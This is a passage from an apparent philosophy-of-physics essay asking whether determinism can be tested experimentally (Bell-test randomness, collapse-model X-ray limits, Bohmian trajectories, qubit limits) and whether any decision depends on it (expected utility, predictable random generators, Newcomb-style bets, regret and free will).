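A higher value also shows how much of the output was not predetermined. In trials where the hidden state fixes all four answers, S is at most 2. In the rest it cannot exceed 4, since it combines four correlations that each lie between −1 and 1. If q is the share of trials in which the hidden state leaves some answer open, then

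S ≤ 2(1 − q) + 4q, so q ≥ (S − 2)/2

If the true value were 2.42, as measured in Delft, at least 21 per cent of trials would not have been predetermined. At the quantum maximum, the minimum is 41 per cent. People can therefore certify random numbers without trusting the device's maker, and Shalm and colleagues planned to use their equipment for a public service that publishes random numbers.

Choosing the settings takes random numbers too, but a test can produce more randomness than it uses, which is called *randomness expansion*. Suppose Alice and Bob run a million rounds and keep their settings fixed in all but about a thousand, picked at random. In those rounds they choose their settings at random to check S. Picking the rounds and their settings takes about 13,400 random bits. If S stays near the quantum maximum, the results could contain hundreds of thousands of bits that nobody could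 have predicted.

*Randomness amplification* starts with weaker randomness, because the bits that choose the settings may be partly predictable from the hidden state. Del Santo and Gisin report results showing that an arbitrarily small amount of independence is enough to generate virtually unlimited randomness. They conclude that if a single event in the history of the universe was not fully determined beforehand, people could use it to produce as many undetermined events as they like.

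But we have to assume both locality and a first undetermined event, and Del Santo and Gisin say that physics cannot demonstrate the latter. In Bohm's theory, the starting positions fix every result, yet a Bell test still reaches 2.83 because the result at one end can depend on the setting at the other. Cryptographers need only unpredictability, and the certified numbers would still be unpredictable to anyone who cannot know the starting positions more precisely than the Born distribution allows.

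## Telling a question with no observable consequences from one whose consequences are unexamined

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that people could work out the stars' shapes, distances, sizes and movements, but could never know their chemical composition. He reasoned that nobody can touch a star, so everything we learn about one has to come through sight.

The evidence against Comte was already twenty years old. In 1814 the German lens-maker Joseph von Fraunhofer had spread sunlight through a prism and mapped more than 500 dark lines, where particular colours were missing. Nobody knew what caused them. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff, working with Robert Bunsen in Heidelberg, found that two of the lines match the yellow light of a flame sprinkled with salt. When he passed sunlight through such a flame, the lines became darker. Sodium vapour absorbs the same colours that it emits,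 so the Sun's atmosphere had to contain sodium. Astronomers soon identified elements in other stars, and in 1868 they saw a yellow line in the Sun's light from helium, an element that chemists did not isolate on Earth until 1895.

Because Comte knew of no test for the chemistry of the stars, he concluded that there was none. He was right that he could learn about the stars only from their light, but he wrongly assumed that light carries no trace of its source's chemistry.

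People who call determinism undecidable can make the same mistake. Pauli dismissed Einstein's question about hidden properties ten years before Bell's theorem. But Comte's example doesn't show that every question has a test. We remember his claim because it turned out to be false, and we tend to forget correct claims of the same kind, such as that we would never know how many leaves fell in a certain forest on a certain day two thousand years ago.

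### Four things to check

Before accepting that no observation could decide a question, we can ask:

1. Has anyone proved that the rival theories predict the same observations, or do people only assume it?
2. If there is a proof, which observations does it cover, and which theory does it take for granted?
3. Does the claim concern the bare thesis or a specific version of it?
4. Which other assumptions does the result depend on?

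Comte had no proof that a test was impossible. Without such a proof, a failed search for a test is evidence that none exists only to the extent that the search was thorough, as with Watkins's mermaid. Few physicists looked for a test in the 29 years between Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's argument and Bell's theorem.

Even a proof has limits. The theorems about billiard balls cover only measurements up to a given precision, and the case for a cosmic horizon depends on the standard account of how the universe expands.

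The bare thesis of determinism predicts hardly anything, but particular deterministic and chance theories of physics can make predictions that nobody has checked. People sometimes overlook this difference and conclude that the choice between such theories is a matter of taste.

Someone who declares a test impossible may be relying on a mistaken assumption, as Comte did about light. An experimenter who announces that a theory is false may also be relying on an unproved assumption about what the instrument measures.

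### Why random collapse should make matter glow

In 1986 the physicists GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed a theory in which every particle's wave function collapses at random, whether or not anyone measures it, into a region about 10⁻⁷ metres wide. The collapse rate, λ, is about 10⁻¹⁶ per second for each particle, or once every 300 million years on average.

A pointer on a dial contains perhaps 10²³ particles, so about ten million of them collapse every second. If the pointer is in a superposition of pointing left and pointing right, its particles share one entangled wave, and the first collapse puts the whole pointer on one side. This explains why electrons can spread out like waves while pointers never seem to. A later version, *continuous spontaneous localization*, replaces the sudden collapses with faint random noise that acts constantly on all matter, but it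 has the same two adjustable numbers, the rate λ and the width r_C.

This proposal can be tested, though it might look like just another untestable interpretation, because the noise has side effects. By the uncertainty principle, confining a particle's wave to a smaller region gives the particle a wider range of possible momenta. Noise that keeps localizing particles therefore jostles them, much as water molecules jostle a grain of pollen. This should slowly warm matter. It should also make charged particles emit radiation, as they do whenever they accelerate, so a tank of xenon in a dark cave should glow very faintly with X-rays.

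Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, explain how to calculate the glow. If the wavelength is longer than an atom's nucleus but much shorter than the whole atom, the protons radiate in step and strengthen each other, while the electrons radiate independently. The emission rate is then proportional to

N_p² + N_e

where N_p and N_e are the numbers of protons and electrons. Xenon has 54 of each, so an atom emits 2,970 times as much as a single charge would. At wavelengths closer to the size of the atom, the electrons also begin to radiate in step with the nucleus. Their charge is opposite, so they cancel part of its radiation. At much longer wavelengths the cancellation is complete, because the noise pushes the whole neutral atom in the same direction.

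### What the underground detectors found

Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose independently suggested that gravity causes collapse. If an object is in a superposition of two places, the difference between the two arrangements of its mass has a gravitational energy E, and the superposition should last for about

τ = ħ/E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Heavier objects have a larger E, so they collapse sooner. For particles of zero size E would be infinite and collapse instantaneous, so the theory has to smear each particle's mass over some width R₀. The smaller R₀ is, the stronger the collapse. One way to choose R₀ without adding a new constant to physics is to use the distance over which an atomic nucleus actually spreads as it vibrates in a crystal. For cold germanium, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres.

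In 2021 physicists tested this version in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain that blocks nearly all cosmic rays. They used Diósi's equations, in which random noise causes the collapse and so makes matter radiate. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reviews the result, and its writers include several of the experimenters. A germanium detector ran for about 62 days and recorded 576 events in the relevant range of energies, where known radioactivity should have produced about 506. The excess was too small to be convincing evidence of collapse. If R₀ were 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, the value for germanium, the paper's formula predicts roughly 140,000 extra events. The data require R₀ to be above 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times that value.

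XENONnT, a dark-matter detector in the same laboratory, contains 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon. Aprile and colleagues searched four months of its data for the X-rays that collapse should produce, and found no significant excess. For continuous spontaneous localization, the strength of the glow depends on λ divided by the square of r_C. They found that this ratio is below 3.7 × 10⁻³ per second per square metre, with 95 per cent confidence. At a width of 10⁻⁷ metres, that means

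λ < 3.7 × 10⁻³ × (10⁻⁷)² = 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ per second

The upper limit on the rate is 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ with 90 per cent confidence, so Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber's rate of 10⁻¹⁶ is about three times too high. Aprile and colleagues reach the same conclusion, reporting that the original values lie 9.1 standard deviations from the best fit to their data and that no experiment had previously excluded those values.

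A factor of three is not much, since the original proposal gave only orders of magnitude, and a supporter could lower λ to 10⁻¹⁷. But the rate can't be lowered indefinitely, because the theory still has to explain why we never see pointers in two places at once. Physicists often set the minimum rate by requiring a barely visible disc of graphene, about 10 micrometres in radius, to collapse within a hundredth of a second, roughly the shortest time the eye can resolve. The gravitational version also has limits on both sides. XENONnT has raised the minimum R₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, and the same requirement about the eye, applied to an object 10 micrometres across, sets a maximum of around 10⁻⁷ metres. Better detectors could raise the minimum above the maximum, leaving this version with no possible value of R₀.

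### What the limits leave untouched

Curceanu and colleagues argue that the 2021 experiment excluded only the combination of Diósi's noise with the germanium value of R₀, although people soon shortened the result to "gravity-related collapse is ruled out". Larger values of R₀ remain possible. Penrose proposed the formula for how long a superposition lasts, but no equation for how it collapses, so his proposal predicts no radiation. Testing the formula directly would mean putting something like a small mirror in a superposition of two places and measuring how long the superposition lasts, which is still too difficult.

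The X-ray limits also depend on the noise being "white", or equally strong at every frequency. To make a charge emit an X-ray, the noise must shake it at the X-ray's frequency, more than 10¹⁷ times per second. Dey, Barker and Datta (2026), in *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing*, argue that noise from a real physical field would fade at high frequencies. They calculate that if it fades above about 10¹² cycles per second, the XENONnT limit at 10⁻⁷ metres weakens to 7.09 × 10⁻³ per second. That is about 200 trillion times the limit for white noise, and far too high to rule out the original rate.

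Collapse theories are still testable. Curceanu and colleagues insist that anyone who appeals to such "coloured" noise must say how it varies with frequency and then check it against experiments sensitive to lower-frequency noise. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report one such experiment in *A High-Contrast Bragg Atom Interferometer for Testing Continuous Spontaneous Localization*. They sent rubidium atoms along two paths at once and recombined them, which produces an interference pattern that collapse noise would blur. Their limit, for a width of 10⁻⁵ metres, is 1.27 × 10⁻⁵ per second. XENONnT's limit at that width is over 30 million times tighter, but it holds only if the noise stays strong at X-ray frequencies, which the atom experiment does not assume.

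Dey and colleagues propose a more sensitive slow test. Two levitated nanospheres with the same charge repel each other, which should reduce the random variation in the distance between them. Collapse noise would increase that variation. If experimenters cooled the spheres to a millionth of a degree above absolute zero and still saw the reduction after 140 days, the collapse rate λ would have to be below about 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ per second. That would exclude the original rate even for coloured noise.

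No result from these experiments can settle whether anything happens by chance. If they rule out one random law, others remain, including the textbook theory and the same law with a lower rate. If a detector finds the glow, the noise behind it could still follow deterministic laws and only look random, like the cipher machine's output, though Bell's theorem would require a deterministic theory of the noise to give up locality or one of the theorem's other assumptions.

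Collapse does not have to involve noise. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (Jusufi, Singleton and Lobo, 2026) presents a gravitational theory with a deterministic equation. They say the theory escapes the Gran Sasso limit. Such a theory still has to explain what selects one result over another and why the results follow the Born rule.

The experiments can still change a reasonable person's credence in determinism. Suppose someone gives 15 per cent to chance theories that predict a certain glow, 5 per cent to deterministic theories that predict the same glow, 45 per cent to other chance theories and 35 per cent to other deterministic ones. Their credence in determinism is 40 per cent. If experimenters detect the glow, that credence falls to 25 per cent, and if they rule the glow out, it rises to about 44. But among the theories that predict the glow,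 detecting it leaves the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of chance.

### A speed where there should be none

Supporters of Bohmian mechanics have the kind of proof that Comte lacked, but it assumes that particles start in the Born distribution. Some physicists, such as Antony Valentini, have asked what we would observe if the early universe had started outside that distribution. The proof also doesn't show that Bohm's law is the only one that works. Other laws can move the particles differently and still keep the same number in each place, just as water can circulate in a pond without changing its level.

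In 2025 Violetta Sharoglazova and colleagues reported in *Nature* an experiment that they said challenges Bohmian mechanics. They used light trapped between two mirrors, which behaves like particles with mass moving in a plane. The light travelled along a channel towards a step that was too high for particles of its energy to climb. A classical ball would bounce off the step. A quantum wave also reflects, but it reaches a short way into the step, fading exponentially. A second channel began at the step, next to the first, and light crossed into it at a known rate J.

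The second channel serves as a clock, because a fast particle has less time to cross over while it travels a given distance. At a short distance x past the step, the share of the light in the second channel is about

(Jx/v)²

where v is the speed. J was about 4 × 10¹⁰ per second. For particles moving at 2,000 kilometres per second, about 4 per cent of the light at a depth of 10 micrometres would be in the second channel, and at half that speed it would be 16 per cent. When the light had enough energy to climb the step, speeds measured this way agreed with Bohm's law. In the forbidden region the clock still gave thousands of kilometres per second. Bohm's law gives a speed of zero there, because a steady, fading wave has no flow.

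Aurélien Drezet, Dustin Lazarovici and Bernard Michael Nabet published a reply in *Nature* in 2026. They had already argued in a preprint, *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"* (Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet, 2025), that the experiment does not challenge Bohm's theory. The experimenters calculated the "speed" from the amount of light in each channel. Bohm's theory predicts the same amounts as ordinary quantum mechanics, and therefore the same "speed", so the result could contradict Bohm's theory only if it contradicted ordinary quantum mechanics too.

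Drezet and colleagues also explain how light can be in the second channel without moving there at the time. In the forbidden region, the wave combines two patterns that cancel in the second channel at the edge of the step. One pattern fades faster than the other, so they no longer cancel further in. On this account, the particles entered earlier, when the light first arrived, and the clock measures the difference between the two rates of fading. The mirrors also leak a little, which gives the particles a small Bohmian speed of about 30 kilometres per second.

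The experimenters answered their critics in *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* (Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis, 2025, later updated). They agree that Bohm's theory gives the right amounts of light, but say they were testing its law of motion. They say leakage explains a speed of 30 kilometres per second, not 2,000, and that the arrival of a pulse is the wrong thing to study because their light behaves like a laser that has settled into a single steady pattern. Since the clock works when the light can climb the step, they think critics must explain without assuming Bohm's law why it would fail in the forbidden region.

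In *Is Bohmian mechanics missing some motion?*, Waegell (2026) disputes the claim about a steady pattern. He thinks the light moved as pulses and the camera recorded their average over time. He also simulated steady states and found that the clock gave the wrong speed for them, especially at low energies.

The challenge depends on the second channel still measuring speed in the forbidden region. Drezet and colleagues' account of the two fading patterns seems to give good reason to doubt that it does, and this account comes from the ordinary wave equation, not from Bohm's law. But Klaers and colleagues are right that the proof of equivalence does not single out Bohm's law. They illustrate this with a different law, under which particles enter the forbidden region, move at a constant speed to a randomly chosen turning point and come back. In a simple case with one channel, this law produces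 the same amount of light at each depth as Bohm's law does.

Their alternative law involves chance, while Bohm's does not, and we cannot tell from the amounts of light which is correct. *Critical reexamination of a recent challenge to Bohmian mechanics* (Di Matteo and Mazzoli, 2026) finds that the data from the two channels also fit both the textbook theory and Edward Nelson's stochastic mechanics, in which particles jitter at random. Nelson's theory includes a velocity of about the measured size, but that velocity points back towards the step and does not move any light from one place to another.

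Even if someone refuted Bohm's law of motion, other deterministic laws would remain possible. In Klaers and colleagues' model, for example, each particle could carry a hidden number that fixes in advance whether it enters and where it turns around.

### Will quantum computers stop improving?

In 2026 the Oxford physicist Tim Palmer proposed a deterministic theory that differs from standard quantum mechanics in a way that engineers working on quantum computers might notice. These computers store information in *qubits*, quantum objects with two possible measurement results. In standard theory, it takes two numbers to describe the state of one qubit, but 2^(N+1) − 2 to describe N entangled qubits. For 300 qubits, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and each of these numbers can have infinitely many digits.

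Palmer (2026), in *Rational Quantum Mechanics*, allows only fractions. The probability of each result must be a whole number divided by some large whole number L, and a similar rule applies to the other number that describes a qubit. Each qubit then carries L bits of information, so N qubits carry N × L bits. The supply of bits grows steadily with the number of qubits, while the numbers to be described roughly double with each new one. If L were 16, the bits would run out at six qubits:

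| Qubits | Numbers in the standard description | Bits available |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 64 |
| 5 | 62 | 80 |
| 6 | 126 | 96 |

For realistic values of L, the maximum number of qubits is close to log₂ L. Palmer thinks gravity determines L, and estimates L from Diósi and Penrose's formula for the energy E. Gravity is very weak, so L is enormous, and small quantum systems behave almost exactly as the standard theory predicts. He gets a maximum of about 200 qubits for quantum dots, 300 for photons and 400 for trapped ions. Even the most extreme case he can think of, a photon with a wavelength comparable to the size of the universe, gives a maximum of only about 1,000.

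The limit matters for algorithms that use the full range of possible states, such as Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers and could break a widely used form of encryption. Palmer cites a design that needs 2,049 perfect qubits to factor a number 2,048 bits long. He predicts that no quantum computer will ever factor such a number better than an ordinary computer. Performance should worsen gradually as a machine approaches the limit, since each number in the description gets fewer bits.

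No machine has come close enough to test this. *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal* (Vicinanza, 2026) describes Helios, a very accurate computer with 98 trapped atoms. Real qubits make errors, so engineers have to combine many of them to imitate a perfect one. By one estimate, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take just under a million imperfect qubits. Palmer expects a test within a few years if the industry keeps to its published plans.

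If a quantum computer factors such a number, Palmer could reply that gravity gives a larger L than he thought. But each extra qubit requires doubling L, so going from 1,000 qubits to 2,049 would multiply L by more than 10³⁰⁰, which would amount to abandoning his estimate. The result would not count against determinism itself, because Bohm's and Everett's theories are deterministic and predict that large quantum computers will work.

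If quantum computers failed to improve, the result would be harder to interpret. Engineers might not have found a way to control enough qubits, so Palmer's supporters would need to show that the errors grew as his theory predicts. If the errors did grow that way, standard quantum mechanics would be wrong, and so would Bohm's and Everett's theories in their usual forms.

But the limit does not depend on the part of Palmer's theory that makes it deterministic. He represents a qubit's state as a list of L possible results, in which the share of each result equals its probability. A hidden reordering of the list, which reflects how the qubit is related to the rest of the universe, fixes the result that actually occurs. His companion paper, *Impossible Counterfactuals, Discrete Hilbert Space and Bell's Theorem* (2026), describes measurement as a chaotic process that settles into a stable state,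 and equally as a loss of information. In a simple example, a state labelled 1010 loses its last digit at each step until only the 1 remains, while 0010 ends as 0. (To deal with Bell's theorem, Palmer denies that the exact measurement settings are independent of the hidden state, though he says that the settings experimenters deliberately choose are unaffected.)

Someone who believes in chance could keep the list and the limit of 1,000 qubits, but drop the hidden reordering and say that nature picks a result from the list at random. The bits would still run out at the same point. The physicist Paul Davies had already argued for a limit of about 400 qubits on the grounds that the universe can hold only about 10¹²² bits. His argument does not depend on whether measurement results are fixed beforehand. If quantum computers did stop improving where Palmer predicts, that would be strong evidence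 that quantum states contain a finite amount of information, but much weaker evidence that the past determines the future.

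## Whether any decision depends on the answer

A woman deciding whether to insure her house against fire needs to know how likely a fire is and what it would cost her. She doesn't seem to need to know whether the past has already determined if the house will burn. If every decision is like hers, the question of determinism has no practical importance, even if it has a true answer and experiments provide evidence about it.

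### Why the same bet is right either way

Decision theorists usually rank actions by *expected utility*. To find it, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability if someone takes the action, and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is the action, o is a possible outcome and u(o) is its value. The probabilities are credences, so they can reflect either knowledge of an objective chance or ignorance.

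Suppose a ticket costs $12 and pays $30 if a coin lands heads. Nothing fixes the result beforehand, and the buyer knows that the chance of heads is one half. She can apply the *Principal Principle*, which David Lewis proposed in 1980. Under this principle, anyone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance:

C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

E stands for any other admissible evidence, which roughly means evidence that bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. Records of past tosses are admissible, but a trustworthy report from the future is not. The buyer's credence in heads should therefore be one half, which gives the ticket an expected gain of ½ × $18 − ½ × $12 = $3.

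Suppose that the coin obeys deterministic laws and the buyer knows nothing that favours either side. *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* describes Lewis's picture, in which the laws and the history up to a moment give the chances at that moment. Lewis concluded that in a deterministic world every chance is 0 or 1. Werndl, who finds a chance of one half in her wheel of fortune, disagrees. On Lewis's view, the buyer doesn't know whether the chance of heads is 0 or 1, so her credence in heads is the average, ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and her expected gain is still $3. Someone who is 40 per cent confident in determinism has the same credence, 0.4 × ½ + 0.6 × ½ = ½, so she can buy the ticket without deciding whether determinism is true.

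This argument works for any decision that meets two conditions. The probability of each outcome given each action must be the same whether or not determinism is true, and so must the value of each outcome. If both conditions hold, learning the answer cannot change which action is best.

A doctor deciding whether to repeat a failed treatment needs to know whether the cause of the failure will persist, and determinism doesn't settle that. Suppose one dose of a drug cures 60 per cent of patients, and a patient is still ill after the first dose. If a permanent trait fixes who responds, a second dose is useless. If each dose has an independent 60 per cent chance of working, a second is well worth trying. But a second dose could also work 60 per cent of the time if the past fixes every result, because the cure might depend on something that changes from day to day, such as what the patient has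 eaten. The doctor can find out whether the cause persists by giving second doses.

Some people also dislike betting when they don't know the odds. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. That preference depends on what they know about the urns, so it gives them no reason to care whether the draw is deterministic.

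### When someone else can see the hidden state

The first condition could fail if determinism lets an opponent know the result in advance. Many programs get their random numbers from the Mersenne Twister, a deterministic procedure. Its output passes many statistical tests of randomness, but anyone who sees enough of it can calculate the rest.

A much smaller generator shows how this is possible. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (Galvão, de Lima and colleagues, 2026) describes a register that holds three binary digits. At each step the digits move one place to the right and the last one drops out. The new first digit is 1 if the old first and last digits differed, and 0 if they matched. Starting from 101, the register goes through 010, 001, 100, 110, 111 and 011 before it returns to 101. If the digits that drop out are used as the output, it begins 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The first three digits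 are everything the register contained at the start, so an observer who sees only those can work out all the others.

The Mersenne Twister stores 624 32-bit numbers. It scrambles each number before outputting it, but anyone can reverse the scrambling, so 624 successive outputs are enough to reconstruct all the stored numbers. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (Abdolrahimi Zarnagh and Motazedifard, 2026) presents a program that predicts the generator's output by recovering its internal state, and a neural network that predicted the later states correctly every time.

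Suppose the $12 ticket now depends on the generator's next digit instead of a coin. A greedy seller who can predict the digit will offer the ticket only when it will lose, so the offer is evidence against winning. *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* discusses this effect for people who receive offers from a rich bookmaker. If the buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent probability that she is dealing with such a seller, her credence in winning should fall from 50 to about 47 per cent, and the ticket is still a good buy. If that probability is above one third, she should refuse.

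A source's safety depends on who has the information, not on whether the source is deterministic. The cipher machine with the sealed secret number is just as deterministic as the Mersenne Twister, but it is safe because nobody knows how to predict it. If a company generates its passwords from radioactive decays that nothing fixed beforehand, a thief who photographs the list still knows every password.

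Galvão and colleagues prefer quantum generators because a deterministic one is secure only while opponents lack the starting number and enough computing power. They are right that no opponent, however powerful, could know an undetermined result before it happens. But a determined result is equally secure if it depends on a hidden state that nobody can discover, as certified quantum random numbers do in Bohm's theory. Abdolrahimi Zarnagh and Motazedifard report that none of their methods could predict quantum sequences, and they attribute this to the absence of any underlying algorithm. But they built those methods to break two much weaker kinds of generator, so a good cipher would presumably have resisted them too.

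A security engineer should therefore ask who could predict the random numbers. Learning that determinism is true would matter to her only if it made her more confident that an opponent could discover the hidden state that determines them, and the existence of such a state is little reason to think an opponent could.

In an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death has predicted whether a man will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting in the city it predicted. If the man chooses for himself, he will almost certainly die. For a small fee, he can let a coin decide, and because Death cannot predict the coin, he would have an even chance of surviving. Paying seems sensible, and it doesn't matter whether the coin's fall is undetermined or is determined but unknown to Death.

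Ahmed meant the story as an objection to *causal decision theory*, which ranks actions by what they would cause. Death is already in one of the two cities. Whatever odds the man assigns, he must think at least one city is no more dangerous than following the coin, and he can go there for free. The theory therefore implies that he should keep his money. Lu defends the theory in *On Dicing with Death* by questioning both Death's powers of prediction and the coin. In another of Ahmed's cases, determinism itself matters.

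### Betting on the Past

Ruth must either raise her arm or keep it down, and whichever she does counts as a bet on a proposition P. P is the claim that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that she keeps her arm down. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives these payoffs:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
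| Keep arm down | win $1 | lose $10 |

Ruth is certain that determinism is true. If she keeps her arm down, the past and the laws must have guaranteed it, so P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. The other two results cannot happen. Ahmed thinks she should obviously keep her arm down.

Causal decision theorists have trouble agreeing because of how they handle an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains either $1 million or nothing, and an open box contains $1,000. A player can take the closed box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box. On average, players who take only the closed box get $990,000, and players who take both get $11,000.

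But the million is already in the closed box or it isn't, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either case. Causal decision theorists therefore take both. They hold fixed whatever the choice cannot affect and ask which action would then produce the better result. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because they count the choice as evidence about what it contains.

Ruth cannot affect yesterday or the laws, so a causal decision theorist will hold P fixed. If q is her credence in P, the expected values are

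raise: 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

keep down: q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Raising her arm is $9 better for Ruth whatever q is, so causal decision theory favours the bet she is sure to lose over the one she is sure to win. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, Ahmed concludes that the theory "stands refuted".

If Ruth is not certain of determinism, her best bet may depend on how confident she is in it. If she keeps her arm down but nothing guaranteed this beforehand, P is false and she loses $10. Let d be her credence that the past and the laws guaranteed it, supposing that she keeps her arm down. On the evidential calculation, keeping it down is worth d − 10(1 − d), or 11d − 10, while raising it loses $1 in any case. Keeping it down is better only if d is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. An evidential decision theorist who is 90 per cent confident should therefore keep her arm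 down, and one who is 70 per cent confident should raise it. The decision doesn't depend on confidence in determinism for causal decision theorists, who raise their arms whatever they believe.

### What to hold fixed

Some philosophers are willing to accept the causal answer. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, thinks the case looks just like Newcomb's problem. P is in effect a prediction that Ruth will keep her arm down. It would be good news if the past contained that prediction, but she can do nothing about it now, so she may as well do whatever pays more in either case.

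Schwarz also suspects that the opposite intuition comes partly from how people imagine the bet being settled. Nobody can inspect the whole universe as it was at noon yesterday. If a bookmaker instead pays out by watching Ruth's arm, her winnings depend on her arm, which she controls, and a causal decision theorist will keep it down. To get Ahmed's result, we have to suppose that Ruth cares whether P is true, even if nobody checks. If determinism is in doubt, watching her arm won't settle the bet anyway, because an arm that stays down looks the same whether or not the past guaranteed it.

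A related case troubles Schwarz more. Suppose Ruth has strong evidence for a particular deterministic law. Raising her hand counts as affirming the law, and keeping it down counts as denying it. She cares only about affirming truths and denying falsehoods. Surely she should affirm the law, but Kment shows that the best-known version of causal decision theory never ranks affirming it above denying it.

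Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that this applies to every theory on which an action's value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that one does it. No such theory can recommend both affirming well-supported deterministic laws and taking the equivalent of two boxes when the "prediction" is a fact about the distant past.

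Suppose Ruth is 90 per cent confident in the law, and let H be the claim that the past was such that, under this law, she raises her hand. Suppose also that her confidence in the law stays the same whichever choice she imagines making. If she imagines raising her hand, she must give H a probability of at least 90 per cent. If she imagines keeping it down, she must give H at most 10 per cent. So she cannot treat both the past and the law as independent of her choice unless her confidence in the law is 50 per cent or less.

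The replies differ over what to give up. Cian Dorr keeps the laws fixed and says that if Ruth had acted differently, the distant past would have been slightly different. This view gives the answers Ahmed wants in both cases, but it gives the wrong answer for a third bet that Kment describes, on the laws combined with yesterday's actual state. James Joyce suggests that the reasoning about Newcomb's boxes does not apply to Betting on the Past. Fusco defends causal decision theory by treating laws as predictors and rejecting one of the assumptions in Elga's proof.

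Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep most of causal decision theory but give no weight to outcomes that would require breaking a law of nature. In their example, Simone can bet that the past was in a certain state, and she is 99 per cent sure that it was. She wins a car worth $10,000 if she is right and loses $10 if she is wrong. But she knows that this past state and the laws together guarantee that she will not bet. The usual causal calculation values the bet at about $9,900, even though she could win only if a law of nature were broken. Once she ignores that outcome, the bet is worth −$10 and she refuses it.

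Kment combines the two theories. Ruth should assess her options evidentially on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her action, and causally on the assumption that they don't. She should then average the results, weighting each by how probable she thinks its assumption is. On this view, belief in determinism affects how people ought to make decisions, whether or not determinism affects their freedom.

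This changes very few decisions, though it seems to seriously weaken the idleness claim. People who believe in determinism know that most of the actions they consider would break a law of nature, but they usually don't know which ones. Sandgren and Williamson think such people should weigh their options in the ordinary way. Someone choosing between a train and a bus, for example, doesn't care exactly where the atoms were yesterday. The exceptions are people like Ruth and Simone, whose payoffs depend on such facts.

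### James on regret

The second condition was that outcomes are worth the same whether or not determinism is true. William James denied this in an 1884 lecture, *The Dilemma of Determinism*. He had read about a man in Brockton, Massachusetts, who murdered his wife because she bored him. James took our regret over the murder to mean that something else ought to have happened. If determinism is true, nothing else could have happened. A determinist who still regrets the murder must therefore see the universe as a place where what ought to be is impossible, and James called this view pessimism.

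A determinist could say instead that the murder was for the best, as a necessary part of a good whole. But then regretting it is a mistake, and the past made that mistake as unavoidable as the murder, so the world still contains something that ought not to be there. James considered another reply, that crimes and regrets are both worth having because they deepen our understanding of good and evil. He feared that people who believed this would stop caring what they did. He preferred to believe in a world where some things really could have gone better.

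William James didn't think the facts could show that we live in a world where more than one outcome is possible. He could walk home from his lecture along Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. Once he had taken one, he argued, nobody could tell from the result whether the other had been possible.

His dilemma depends on the step from "something else ought to have happened" to "something else could have happened, given exactly the same past". People wish that an earthquake had not struck a city without supposing that the laws of nature allowed any other outcome. A woman can regret an unkind remark even if she thinks the past made it inevitable, and her regret may stop her from making another. But if she is a determinist, she cannot think that she might have kept quiet with everything up to that moment just as it was. For some people that thought is the worst part of regret, so the answer affects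 how they should feel about the past, though it is much less clear that it affects what they should do next.

### Whether chance gives anyone control

Blame has more effect on what people do, since it influences whom they forgive, trust or fire. Many people suspect that blame would be unfair if determinism were true. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen turned this suspicion into an argument. If determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and the state of the world before we were born. Neither is up to us, so our actions aren't up to us either.

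Adding an undetermined event to the causes of an action doesn't appear to give anyone more control over it. Van Inwagen also imagined God rewinding the world many times to the moment before a woman decides whether to lie. If nothing determines her choice, she lies in some replays and tells the truth in others. Until she chooses, her character, her reasons and her efforts to be honest are the same in every replay. So nothing about her explains why she lied in one and told the truth in another, and the difference seems to be luck.

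If both arguments are sound, nobody is fully responsible for anything, whichever answer is true, so the answer makes no difference to blame. *Compatibilists* agree that it makes no difference, but on the grounds that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025) traces this view to the Stoics, especially Chrysippus, who thought that actions are up to us if their causes flow through us.

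Compatibilists can point to distinctions people already make. One clerk takes money from the till because he wants a holiday, and another takes it because a robber is pointing a gun at him. The first clerk would have left the money alone if he had cared more about honesty. The second acted under a threat that few people could resist. We blame only the first, and the difference between them is the same whether or not the past fixed what each would do.

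In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. Suppose a man has a device in his brain that he knows nothing about. If he were about to vote against a certain candidate, the device would make him vote for her. But he votes for her for his own reasons, so the device does nothing. He could not have voted against her, but he still seems responsible for his vote. Critics reply that the device would need a reliable early sign of how he would vote. To assume there is such a sign, they say, is to assume that something already determines his choice, which is the point in dispute.

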